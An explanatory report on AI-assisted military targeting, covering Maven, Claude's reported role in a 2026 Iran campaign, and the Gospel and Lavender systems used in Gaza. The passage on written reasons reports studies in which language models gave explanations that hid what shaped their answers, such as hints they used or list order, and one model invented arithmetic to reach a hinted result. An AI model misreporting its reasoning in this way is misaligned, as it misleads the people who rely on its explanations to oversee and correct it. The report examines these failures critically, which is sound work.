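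On 60 legal questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini answered 73.3 percent correctly without the method and 81.7 percent with the best version of it, a gain of about five questions. Two other versions lowered its score. Giving the model a single set of instructions for the whole procedure raised GPT-4o-mini's score to 78.3 percent but lowered that of Llama 3, a smaller model from Meta, from 68.3 to 53.3 percent. All the models are weak by current standards, so the scores don't reliably show what a newer model could do.

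The human judgements in the experiment had problems too. Pairs of law students supplied 20 sets of criteria and weights, and the researchers discarded 12 of them as invalid or inconsistent. A model that proposes coherent weights could therefore help a commander whose own weights would be inconsistent. However, the consistency check does not measure whether the weights are good, because a staff can set the wrong priorities consistently.

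*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) presents a way to put a model's inferences about a person's preferences into plain language that the person can edit. In experiments with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on choosing films, participants' edits improved the model's predictions of choices it had not been given. A commander could correct proposed weights in the same way, although better predictions of the commander's choices would not be evidence that those choices are right.

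### Why written reasons may mislead

With a fixed formula, an officer can recompute X's score of 6.5 by hand, or change a weight and see which entries change rank, though the formula may still be bad. If a language model supplied all the scores and weights, the officer can check the arithmetic but not the judgements behind them.

When a language model ranks threats directly, it gives the officer a ranked list and a paragraph of reasons. Those reasons may be sensible but have little to do with how the model produced the ranking. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) describes this kind of gap using a distinction from economics between stated preferences, the principles a model gives when asked, and revealed preferences, the pattern in its actual choices.

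In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) compared what influenced models' choices with the reasons the models gave. They asked twelve models to recommend one of five invented hotels, randomly varying the guest rating, price, position on the list and other attributes. They used thousands of choices per model to estimate how much each attribute affected the recommendations. The stated reasons matched these weights only in part, with rank correlations between 0.59 and 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match. On average, the models recommended the first hotel on the list 3.7 percentage points more often than the fifth. For Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the gap was about 26 points. At most 0.7 percent of the reasons mentioned position. One model cited the hotel's brand in up to 55 percent of its reasons, although brand had almost no influence on the choices.

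A model may weigh military reports quite differently from information about hotels. But the entries in a target list also come in some order, and an officer who reads only the model's reasons would not learn whether that order affected the result.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gathers similar evidence about chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning that many models write out before they answer. In one experiment, researchers included a suggested answer in the question as a hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using the hint only about 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. In another case, a model worked backwards from a hint that the answer was 4 and invented the arithmetic to reach it. Barez and colleagues note an objection that such tests can overstate the problem.

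A model's written reasoning sometimes does reflect how it reached its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which written reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to solve the task, and other research in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. Barez and colleagues would keep using written reasoning for communication and monitoring, but test separately whether it reflects what produced the answer.

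A staff could run such tests on a target ranking by shuffling the list, or deleting a fact that the model gave as its reason, and asking again. If the top ten change after a shuffle, something other than the evidence affected the ranking. With enough trials, the staff could estimate the weights behind a direct ranking, much as Baig and colleagues did for hotels. In their audit, the weights barely changed across nine wordings of the request. But weights averaged over thousands of choices cannot explain why the model ranked a particular building third on a given morning.

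### The case for a model that reads every file

A language model may be more useful for reading target files than for ranking targets, because a file can contain evidence that its own label is wrong. For example, an old entry might describe a depot, while a later report mentions children at the gate and a business directory lists a clinic at the address. A reviewer with 29 minutes per target may never open the directory, but a model could compare all three documents, and do the same for every target on the list.

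Suppose 20 of 1,000 entries are wrong, and a model flags 80 percent of the wrong entries and, by mistake, 5 percent of the correct ones. It would produce 65 flags, of which 16 are real errors and 49 are false alarms. At four person-hours per entry, checking the flags would take 260 hours, compared with 4,000 hours to vet the whole list. Three-quarters of the flags are false, but each false flag adds only four hours of work, whereas a false alarm from a detector that searches for targets adds a civilian site to the list. These rates are invented, but with similar numbers, a headquarters that cannot vet everything would do much better with the model than without it.

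Four wrong entries would remain among the 935 that nobody checked, and officers might trust those entries more because the software had not flagged them. The model also cannot find a contradiction unless the files contain one. Like a second team of reviewers, it needs evidence that does not come from the same database. Roux and van Vuuren make the general point that good algorithms cannot compensate for missing or poor data.

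Woodcock and Dorsey object to asking whether software outperforms error-prone humans, because people and software produce the result together. They argue that delay in the targeting process gives staff time to doubt and verify. A headquarters could use the hours saved by software to check more entries or to strike more targets.

A flag's usefulness also depends heavily on what it does. If it only takes one point off the score, a wrong entry with 8.4 points drops to 7.4 and still ranks above X. If it removes the entry from the list until someone resolves the contradiction, the entry is held back whatever its score.

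## What official documents and demonstrations show about the Maven Smart System

American headquarters now do much of their targeting work in the Maven Smart System. The software grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to label objects in drone video and reduce the backlog of unwatched footage. To illustrate the backlog, CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites a 2022 estimate by the technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's imagery. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main contractor.

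The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps did much to turn the project into a targeting tool. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the corps developed the software through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Developers revised it in 90-day cycles, and soldiers tested each version, first in simulations and eventually with live fire at practice targets. General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps, judged progress by how efficient targeting became. C4ISRNet reported that he brought elements of Maven with him when he moved to CENTCOM.

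A contract in May 2024 extended the system to thousands of users at five commands (Albon 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A year later it had more than 20,000 users. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 that September (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that the system become a programme of record. That status brings stable, long-term funding (The News International, *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*). NATO and Ukrainian forces also use the software, and Poland is buying it (Defence24, *Polish Armed Forces and artificial intelligence. MoD signs an agreement with Palantir*).

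Press reports often use "Maven" for both the programme and the software. CSIS distinguishes the programme, which also produces computer-vision models, from the Maven Smart System, the platform that displays the models' output alongside other data. A report that "Maven found a target" may therefore refer to a vision model, the platform, or a person using both.

### What a user sees

Maven's main screen is a map. In 2024, CENTCOM's version combined 179 data sources, which could include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Perhaps only one of them, such as an old database entry, records what a given building is. Vision models draw yellow boxes around possible targets in satellite images or live video, and an analyst confirms or rejects each label.

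In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user then selects a marked object, compares the aircraft and other weapons within reach, and orders a strike. The same screen then shows video of the result. In the version Probasco describes, the software also sends the request up the chain of command for approval and stores the damage assessment after the strike. People see different information depending on their role and clearance.

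Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this process used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next by hand. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, reports a similar official count of "six, eight, ten". Copying by hand is slow and introduces mistakes, but it also meant several people handled a detection before a strike, and one of them might have noticed something odd. Using a single screen removes the copying errors and possibly some of those chances to notice a problem.

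Demonstrations are good evidence that a function exists, but they do not show how often staffs use it in wartime, or whether an analyst confirming the hundredth yellow box of the day looks at it as closely as the presenter did.

### Ranking weapons and ranking targets

CSIS describes a recommendation algorithm that proposes aircraft or other weapons for a target that someone has already chosen, and ranks them by constraints such as time to strike, distance and fuel. The Decoder cites Guardian reporting that Palantir's system also accounts for how many of each weapon are in stock and how well they worked against similar targets.

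Most of these quantities are measurable, so an officer can check why one aircraft ranked above another. A poor recommendation can still do harm, for instance by proposing a larger bomb than the target needs. The algorithm also takes the target as given, even if the database entry behind it is wrong.

The public evidence that Maven also ranks the targets themselves is weaker. Palantir's documents list "target management" and "AI-enabled deliberate planning and execution" among the system's basic capabilities, and either label could cover prioritisation. The explicit claims that Maven ranks targets come from unnamed people who spoke to newspapers about the Iran campaign. No public source identifies the attributes Maven would use to rank targets, their weights, or who sets them.

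### The language-model tools

Language models reach the system through a layer that Palantir calls its Artificial Intelligence Platform, or AIP. CSIS reviewed unpublished Palantir documents that describe three tools:

- Maven Threads lets users upload documents and run analyses on them.
- Maven Agent Studio provides interactive assistants that can draw on an organisation's own information and tools.
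- Maven Logic lets people who do not write code build, test and release functions that run on a language model.

Threads seems suited to checking a target file for contradictions, but there is no public information on whether staffs use it that way. Logic is harder to assess from outside because a unit could use it to build its own functions, including one that sorts targets. The unit would then choose the instructions and weights, so another headquarters with the same software might rank the same list differently.

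The documents come from the seller and describe what the tools are for. The parts CSIS quotes contain no results from wartime use. Palantir's best-known demonstration, from 2023, also shows no such results. In it, an analyst asks an assistant about enemy forces, receives possible courses of action and starts to carry one out. CSIS calls the scenario notional because it illustrated planned features.

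A Palantir blog post from March 2026 gives one example that is closer to a working system. An outside program detects objects, the Maven Smart System takes in the detections, and an assistant answers questions about them in ordinary language. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, described a similar use to Katrina Manson for her book on the project, saying that language models can take in thousands of detections and find patterns in them over time. If the assistant receives only the labels and not the images, any pattern it finds may come from the vision model's mistakes.

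The most detailed wartime account concerns logistics. Specialists at U.S. Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, built about 33 applications in Maven during the first two weeks of the Iran war, according to The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*. One summarised diplomatic cables about bases and overflight. Another summarised the previous 24 hours in about 15 seconds, a job that had occupied four to five people for hours. About half of the applications are still in use. All of this comes from one official, and nobody has independently confirmed the time savings.

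Targeting staffs may use summaries in much the same way. A person who had seen a Palantir demonstration told the BBC that officials often used the technology to compile one-page briefs for their superiors (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*).

### What Claude did in the Iran campaign

In early March 2026 The Washington Post, citing two people, reported that Maven, "powered by Claude", had suggested hundreds of targets, given their coordinates and ranked them by importance (quoted in Reece, 2026). The start of the article, reprinted in The News International as *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), cites three people familiar with the system as saying that it helped with real-time targeting and target prioritisation. The Wall Street Journal reported that CENTCOM used Claude for intelligence assessments,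 target identification and simulated battles, according to *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026). Responsible Statecraft reports that Bloomberg's sources called Claude central to the system.

These accounts rely on unnamed sources, and some of the newspapers may have spoken to the same people. The Post's sentence describes the combined system and doesn't specify which part produced the list. Some retellings dropped this distinction. The Jerusalem Post, for example, wrote that Claude suggested the targets and supplied the coordinates.

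Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* and Forecast International's *AI in Iran* dispute that reading. Their texts are nearly identical, so they count as one account. In that account, Claude is an add-on that links Maven's other modules and saves the operator some steps, while separate models detect objects and Claude makes no targeting recommendations of its own.

The account relies mainly on Shashank Joshi, a journalist at The Economist, for the claim that Claude synchronises other parts of the system. Forecast International notes that he does not specify how, and calls its own reconstruction of Maven "somewhat speculative", a caveat missing from Defense One's version. A second argument is that Maven's data fusion and damage assessment are older than language models. This is good evidence that Maven could run without Claude, but a component added later can still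 take over an important job, such as ranking targets.

The BBC's later reporting partly supports the Post. The BBC's sources, including former defence officials and contractors, said analysts used Maven to organise satellite and drone imagery, then fed the data into Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying potential targets. The use they described goes beyond linking modules, but their accounts do not establish that Claude set the order of the list.

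Official statements have been vaguer. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, spoke in March of "a variety of advanced AI tools" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Manson told Tech Policy Press that CENTCOM had not named Maven, although she had reported that it used Maven with Claude. But in September, Stanley said openly that Maven had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets. Palantir maintains that people select and approve every target. Its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in October that AI does not pick targets (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

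Palantir's statements are about who approves a target, while the Post's report is about who proposes targets and in what order. An officer can approve every strike and still be working down a list that a model ranked. Both press accounts could also be largely right. Suppose vision models find the objects, a database supplies the coordinates, and a user asks a language model which entries matter most. The user would see one ranked list from one system, and people could accurately describe the language model's role as either central or minor. Records of what staff asked Claude and how they used the answers could clarify its role, but none are public. That role matters for reliability because an officer can check retrieved entries against their source far more easily than a ranking the model produced itself.

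### The models that replaced Claude

On 27 February 2026, the day before the first strikes on Iran, the Pentagon set a six-month deadline to stop using Anthropic's products because the company would not drop its contract limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Officials and the BBC's sources disagree about when Claude left Maven. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said on 10 September that all Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". Several people told the BBC that the military was still using Claude in late September or early October, including for operations against Iran, and that it was embedded in Maven. The Pentagon announced on 5 October that it had stopped using Claude. Michael may have been referring to the main migration while some users kept the old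 model, but no public source confirms this.

Several models took Claude's place. Sankar said on 11 October that the department uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as models with public weights, such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Developers choose the model for each application. Michael said that Maven users much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than either. He gave no figures on accuracy.

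As a result, a test of Claude from early 2026 would be weak evidence about the tools staffs use now. Even a current test would cover only some of them, because two applications in the same headquarters can run on different models. Models can also weight the same attributes differently, so replacing a model could reorder a target list even if the data and written instructions stay the same. A careful staff would rank its old lists again with the new model and check which entries moved.

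### Claims about speed and staffing

Four figures recur in accounts of what the software achieves. One of them, the count of 2,000 targets in 96 hours, comes from a sworn declaration that Task & Purpose confirmed as authentic in *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*.

| Claim | Who made it | Setting | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 20 people matched a cell of more than 2,000 | Probasco, without a named source | Army exercises, compared with a real cell from the 2003 Iraq war | "Performance", undefined |
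| From 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day with language models | An unnamed official, in Manson's book | Not stated | Targets processed or targets hit, depending on the retelling |
| 2,000 targets in 96 hours | Stanley | Iran, 2026 | Targets attacked |
| Planning for 1,000 strikes cut from 50 people in two weeks to one person in four hours | Sankar | Not stated | Planning time |

Probasco's comparison comes from a study of how the corps developed the software. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. The study has no figures for how many targets either cell handled, how quickly it worked, or how many mistakes it made. It also compares an exercise with a war, and computers and communications improved in other ways during the 20 years between them.

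The figure predates Claude's arrival on classified networks, though it is sometimes used as evidence for language models. Palantir announced Claude's arrival in November 2024, nine months after the interviews ended. Any gains the corps made probably came from computer vision, better access to satellite data and an electronic approval process.

Drew Cukor, the marine colonel who founded Project Maven, offered an explanation for how a small staff could do so much. He said that before such software, staff spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. If that were true of the cell in 2003, its 2,000 people did as much analysis as 60 people working on it full-time. A cell of 20 that collected no data could spend at most a third as much time on analysis. This comparison is rough, because Cukor gave the percentages in an interview and was not referring to that cell,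 but it illustrates that a staff can match another's output while spending fewer hours thinking about the targets.

Probasco attributes the goal of 1,000 decisions an hour to army leaders and says it includes decisions to dismiss a target. If the members of a 20-person cell each worked on separate decisions, they would have an average of 72 seconds for each one.

### From 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day

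The claim about language models comes from an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the Pentagon agency that analyses imagery. CSIS describes the claim as being that language models increased targeting speed fivefold, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision. GZERO Media (2026) says the system could "process" 5,000 targets a day. The book review *Point, click, destroy* says American forces could "identify and hit" that many a day, and the Ukrainian site Hvylya writes as if they had already done so.

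The strike totals show that American forces did not hit 5,000 targets a day in the Iran campaign. At that rate, they would have hit all 13,000 targets in less than three days, but they took 38. On their busiest reported day, they hit just over 1,000. The figure can at most describe how many candidates the system could handle, and public sources do not explain what handling one involves or whether anyone measured it. At the time, the NGA produced Maven's computer-vision models and a different Pentagon office managed its text functions, though the official may still have known the language tools well.

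The baseline for the comparison is also uncertain. CSIS calls the first day in Iran a tenfold increase over what was possible before the Maven Smart System, which implies an earlier limit of about 100 targets a day. That is hard to reconcile with the average of at least 470 aim points a day in Iraq in 2003, even if targets often had several aim points each. That limit may be closer to the number of new targets a staff could develop in a day. Manson herself said the first-day total in Iran need not have been due to AI.

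Stanley's declaration is firmer evidence, because he made it under oath and it concerns a real campaign. Its figures work out to 500 targets a day. But that rate reflects the work of the whole force, including the aircraft, the crews and the target list that CENTCOM had prepared over years, so it cannot show how much the software contributed.

Sankar's comparison comes from the company that sells the system, and Stan's report mentions no test behind it. Fifty people working two ordinary weeks work about 4,000 hours in total, or four hours for each of 1,000 strikes. One person who plans all the strikes in four hours has about 14 seconds for each. That may be enough if planning only means matching aircraft to targets that others have already vetted. If the four hours previously spent on each strike included reading the target folder, the new method has cut most of that reading.

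None of the four figures measures accuracy. If 2 percent of targets are wrong, a staff that processes 1,000 a day passes on 20 mistakes, and one that processes 5,000 passes on 100. To pass on only 20, the faster staff would need an error rate of 0.4 percent. With 20 reviewers on duty around the clock, it would also have less than six minutes to check each target, instead of 29.

CSIS writes that the system can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no error counts. The army could collect them in an exercise such as Scarlet Dragon, where the organisers know what each practice target is. It may already have done so without the counts appearing in Probasco's account, which deliberately leaves out operational details of a system still in use.

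## What users report from Gaza, Ukraine and the US Army

Official figures on targeting software cover speeds and totals, but seldom what a reviewer does with a recommendation. Some of the most detailed descriptions come from Israeli intelligence personnel who worked on the bombing of Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023 and later spoke anonymously to journalists. They described two programs in particular. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommended buildings and other sites to bomb, and Lavender marked people as suspected militants.

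Neither the Gospel nor Lavender was reported to be a language model. The Gospel combined intelligence sources to propose sites, and Lavender assigned scores to people. These users' accounts of reviewing recommendations may still apply to language models, because the reviewer's task is similar, but the error rates they gave do not apply.

### The Gospel and the demand for targets

*‘A mass assassination factory’*, a November 2023 investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, draws on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. One of them said the Gospel handled more data than tens of thousands of intelligence officers could and recommended sites in real time. The sites included the homes of people suspected of belonging to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

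In 2019 the Israeli army set up a unit of several hundred soldiers, the Targets Administrative Division, to produce targets faster with AI. A source who worked there described preparing targets automatically from a checklist, with "no time to delve deep into the target". Staff felt their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. A former intelligence officer said a person looked at each target before an attack but did not need to spend long on it.

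Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the army used to create 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new unit produced 100 a day during the May 2021 operation. GreatReporter's *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) calculates that this is an increase of 72,900 percent on an annual basis, but cautions that the figure compares production rates, not strikes. At 100 a day, the unit would have produced about 1,100 new targets during the 11-day operation, in which the air force struck 1,500.

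The 2021 rate of 100 targets a day also cannot account for the bombing in 2023, when the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days. At that rate, the unit would have supplied 3,500 of them. The others must have come from older files, faster production or wider rules about what to attack. +972 Magazine's sources support the last explanation. A security official who had worked on earlier operations said that the army did not regularly mark the homes of junior Hamas members for bombing during those operations. To his understanding, it could now mark the home of any military operative, regardless of rank. Such a change adds thousands of targets without any improvement in the software.

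The choice of buildings also depended on what officers told staff to look for. In the first five days, the army classed 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed as "power targets", a category that includes residential towers and public buildings. Three sources who had previously worked on such strikes said the army attacked these targets so that civilians would put pressure on Hamas. One recalled being told to look for high-rises where half a floor could be attributed to the group. A perfectly accurate program would find more such buildings, and sooner. The air force's chief of staff told reporters that every attack had a legitimate military target.

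Israel's leadership pressed the army for more targets. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) recounts a cabinet meeting described by the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. About 48 hours into the war, the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, said the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000, and Halevi replied that the army did not have that many approved targets. Ben Daniel argues that AI closed this gap and that killing on the scale seen in Gaza would have been impossible without it.

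The same anecdote leaves room for doubt about that conclusion, because Netanyahu reportedly added that he did not care about targets and wanted buildings brought down. A government with that aim might have ordered very heavy bombing without the software, although officers would have found it harder to justify each strike.

Staff also skipped some available checks to save time. One of +972 Magazine's sources said that officers sometimes bombed on the basis of a rough phone location, killing civilians, when a little more work would have produced a more accurate one.

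OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports the Israeli military's claim that the Gospel helped identify fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties, and notes that critics considered it unproven at best. According to GreatReporter, the military said in June 2024 that the Gospel directed analysts to objects that might be connected to armed groups. Analysts then had to investigate each suggestion independently and get an authorised officer's approval. The source from the targets division described how much of that investigation the pace allowed.

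### Lavender and the 20-second review

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) reports accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers directly involved in using AI to generate targets. They said that the Lavender system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war. Fortune (2024) describes the system's output as a score from 1 to 100, calculated from personal characteristics.

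Such a score is only as reliable as the signs it uses. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined military publications that describe methods that can link someone to an armed group through social contacts, shared chat groups or repeated changes of phone and address. It cautioned that Lavender's exact inputs were not fully accessible. If Lavender did use changes of phone and address, the war itself would have raised many scores, because people move when their homes are bombed, and they borrow or replace phones.

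Abraham's sources said that officers had sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and did not have to find out why the software had marked a person or examine the raw intelligence. One officer normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was male. That check can catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man marked by mistake because of his phone or relatives.

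At 20 seconds each, reviewing 37,000 people takes about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. At four hours each, it would take 148,000 hours, or about six months for a hundred reviewers. The same hundred reviewers could have spent ten minutes on each person and finished in about eight working days. A 20-second review reflects a decision about staffing and pace, as well as the length of the list.

The officers said they knew that about 10 percent of Lavender's identifications were errors. According to Ynetnews, the figure came from the intelligence unit, which checked a random sample, concluded that Lavender was 90 percent accurate and then allowed its extensive use. "Accuracy" must mean precision, the share of people on the list who were correctly identified, rather than the share of Gaza's population classified correctly. A 10 percent error rate across Gaza's more than 1.7 million people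 would mean over 170,000 errors. Even if all 37,000 people on the list were wrongly identified and all of Hamas's estimated 30,000 members were missed, there would be only 67,000.

If the error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were on it by mistake. The true number could be higher, because if the unit used the same records as Lavender to check whether sampled people were militants, it would have missed some of Lavender's errors. A sample from one month also becomes less reliable as people move and phones change hands.

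The 2026 documentary *NAZA*, by Yuval Abraham and Rachel Szor, is named after the Hebrew abbreviation for collateral damage and features 24 anonymous Israeli military insiders. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* reports that an interviewee gave worse figures than the earlier ones, putting the margin of error at 15 percent and saying that Lavender had attributed 60,000 to 70,000 phone numbers to Hamas members. These figures do not simply replace the earlier ones, because the second counts phone numbers rather than people.

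One possible reason for the difference is a change in the threshold, the score above which a person goes on the list. Suppose a list of 30,000 people is 10 percent wrong, and officers lower the threshold until it holds 60,000 people and is 15 percent wrong. Errors rise from 3,000 to 9,000, so 6,000 of the 30,000 new entries are mistakes, a rate of 20 percent compared with 15 percent for the whole list. No witness has said that this explains the two figures, but staff under pressure for more targets had a reason to lower the threshold. "They really shouted at us," one source said of those demands, according to Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*.

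Even a correct identification could lead to a strike that killed only bystanders. Abraham reports that the army usually attacked suspects at home at night and used a tracking tool called "Where's Daddy?" to learn when they arrived. One *NAZA* interviewee described a night of strikes on several Hamas company commanders. The strikes killed their families, but the commanders were out fighting. The Times of Israel notes that the film gives no date for these strikes. If the account is accurate, the commanders were correctly identified but were not at the locations that were hit, and no figure for Lavender's precision includes this kind of error.

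Some officers valued the software for reasons other than speed. One told the Guardian that he and everyone around him had lost people on 7 October, and that the machine made the work easier because it acted "coldly". He trusted it more than a grieving person. This is a serious argument for a consistent procedure, but it also gives officers a reason not to question the output. According to the same sources, the army had at that time cut back the discussions and legal sign-off that used to precede each strike.

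### The Israeli military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian in a written response to questions about Lavender that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives". It called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and denied that it was a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack. The IDF said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions. It also rejected outright any claim of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

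Much of the reply is consistent with the officers' accounts, because it describes what the directives require, while the officers described what they did. An army can require independent examination and still have staff who spend 20 seconds on it. The reply gives no figures for how long analysts took or how many of Lavender's suggestions they rejected.

The two accounts do conflict about the nature of the software. A program that gives each person a score makes a prediction about them, whatever its owner calls it, unlike a database that only stores and links records. A single product can do both, and an army could describe it as a database because an officer must still make the formal identification. Access to the software would quickly settle the question. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* says that without full access, outsiders cannot fully judge the claims in the reporting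 as a whole.

The military replied in more detail after *NAZA* appeared. Fabian's *‘Distorted, misleading, and disingenuous’* summarises a ten-page document of October 2026, in which the military said the interviewees usually knew only the early intelligence stages. An unnamed military source listed the stages in JNS's *‘No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm’*. Analysts compile intelligence, and a separate officer verifies it and decides whether to put the person or place forward. Planners then prepare the strike, lawyers review both the intelligence and the plan, and a commander decides. New information can still stop the attack after that.

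This objection is strongest against claims about final decisions. One *NAZA* interviewee said that commanders had approved killing 500 civilians to reach a single target. The military denies ever planning, approving or carrying out a strike with an expected toll near that number. An analyst who saw an early estimate could have mistaken it for an approval. GreatReporter's *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026) includes the film-makers' reply that their sources included people who took part in final authorisations.

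The objection is weaker against the claims about Lavender, because an analyst who reviewed its output knows how long the review took, whatever happened later. Lawyers and commanders could have caught the analyst's mistakes only if they had evidence from outside the file.

Several witnesses said that the army permitted strikes on junior operatives that were likely to kill up to 20 civilians. The military acknowledges using numerical thresholds, but says that they determined how senior the approving officer had to be, and that this officer still had to judge whether the expected harm was excessive. GreatReporter also describes a separate investigation, based on dozens of military records and more than 100 interviews, which found an order from 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023 that let mid-ranking officers authorise strikes risking as many as 20 civilian lives, including strikes on low-ranking fighters.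 The records are good evidence that the limit of 20 existed, but they do not show how often officers with that authority refused to approve a strike.

### Language models and intercepted communications

Felesteen, a Palestinian newspaper, recounts an earlier Guardian report that Israeli military intelligence had collected huge quantities of intercepted Palestinian communications and was developing an AI model to analyse them. A language model would suit that job, but Felesteen's summary does not specify the type of model. It describes the model's development but not its use in a particular strike.

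A tool like this could help a staff that has far more recordings than Arabic speakers. It would also carry the risk in Christo's fictional case, where nobody who knew the dialect checked the machine translation. Software may also have to transcribe the recordings first, which can introduce more errors.

Precision would also be low, as in a wide search for military buildings, because real threats are rare. If a model searched a million harmless conversations and 100 real threats, wrongly flagging 1,000 of the harmless conversations and finding 90 of the threats, only about 8 percent of its alerts would be correct. Analysts could still find those 90 threats much faster than by searching the whole archive, if they treated each alert as a reason to listen to the conversation and not as a conclusion.

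### Ukrainian drones and an American targeter

In Ukraine, a drone pilot can often see through the camera whether the software has labelled a tractor as a tank, but this check is less useful when the enemy hides. Camouflage also leaves the pilot with a larger share of wrong suggestions. If it halved the success rate of the hypothetical detector described earlier, the detector would find 225 military sites instead of 450 but still raise 475 false alarms. Its precision would fall from 49 to 32 percent, even though it would be no worse at recognising civilian buildings.

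Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, interviewed a Ukrainian drone developer who saw the Minab strike as an example of a danger already familiar from semi-autonomous warfare. His experience is with drones and their guidance software, so it is not evidence about what happened inside an American headquarters. A developer also sees a product differently from the soldiers who use it. Ukrainian forces use the Maven Smart System too, but that alone does not establish that they use its language-model tools.

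The American account comes from Katrina Manson's reporting on Maven. According to GZERO Media's summary, an army targeter who worked in artillery was sceptical of the software at first, but came round to it and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept". Manson worries more broadly that the process now moves so fast that the ability to cross-check is eroding.

A high acceptance rate does not prove that a reviewer has stopped checking. If 95 of 100 suggestions are right, a perfect reviewer accepts 95 and a careless one accepts 100, so their rates are almost the same. They differ only in how they handle the five wrong suggestions, and the account does not include what the targeter did with wrong ones. It is also unclear whether "accept" meant confirming a label on a map or moving a target closer to a strike.

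Each step in the targeter's change of mind may have been reasonable. Someone who checks 100 suggestions and finds them all correct has good grounds for more trust. But a program that is wrong once in every 100 cases has about a 37 percent chance of getting 100 in a row right, if its errors are independent. At 1,000 suggestions a day, it would make about ten mistakes. After his good experience, the targeter would have expected none of them. Controlled studies of over-reliance have examined how people respond in that position.

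### How far the testimony carries

The number of witnesses is small, and adding up the published totals would overstate it. +972 Magazine had seven sources for the Gospel and six for Lavender, and it shared the Lavender accounts with the Guardian, so the two outlets' reports do not independently confirm each other. In Los Tiempos' *NAZA* (2026), the film's directors write that they published some of its testimony almost immediately in earlier articles, so some of the 24 people in the film may be the same officers. The 24 also discuss different subjects, and The Times of Israel could identify at least one who described Lavender. The 20-second figure comes from one officer, although several others described the army's general reliance on the system.

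Anonymity protects these witnesses from a real risk. WBOI's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026) reports that Netanyahu threatened to revoke the directors' citizenship, and he has also demanded that those who spoke be prosecuted. But anonymity also keeps readers from judging what each witness was in a position to know. In a September 2026 statement, the IDF objected that nobody could verify whether the speakers had served in the military. The IDF's detailed description of its approval stages also came from an unnamed source, so it has the same limitation.

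Editing can make a witness sound more certain than they were. The Times of Israel compared the film's subtitles with the spoken words and found that the subtitles had turned a remark about an approval of "like, 500 for a single person" into a firmer statement about approval to kill 500. It also criticised the directors for not seeking the military's response before release. The directors say that they compared what witnesses told them with classified documents, looked into particular strikes and spoke to over 100 people, but viewers cannot inspect most of that material.

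People who agree to speak may differ from those who do not. According to the directors, most of the film's witnesses served in prestigious intelligence units, and some hoped that speaking would force the Israeli public to face what the army had done. An analyst who spent hours on each file and thought the system worked well would have had less reason to risk speaking. But not every witness was a critic. WBOI notes that some saw themselves as cogs in a necessary war machine, and several officers described conduct that could get them prosecuted, which people seldom invent.

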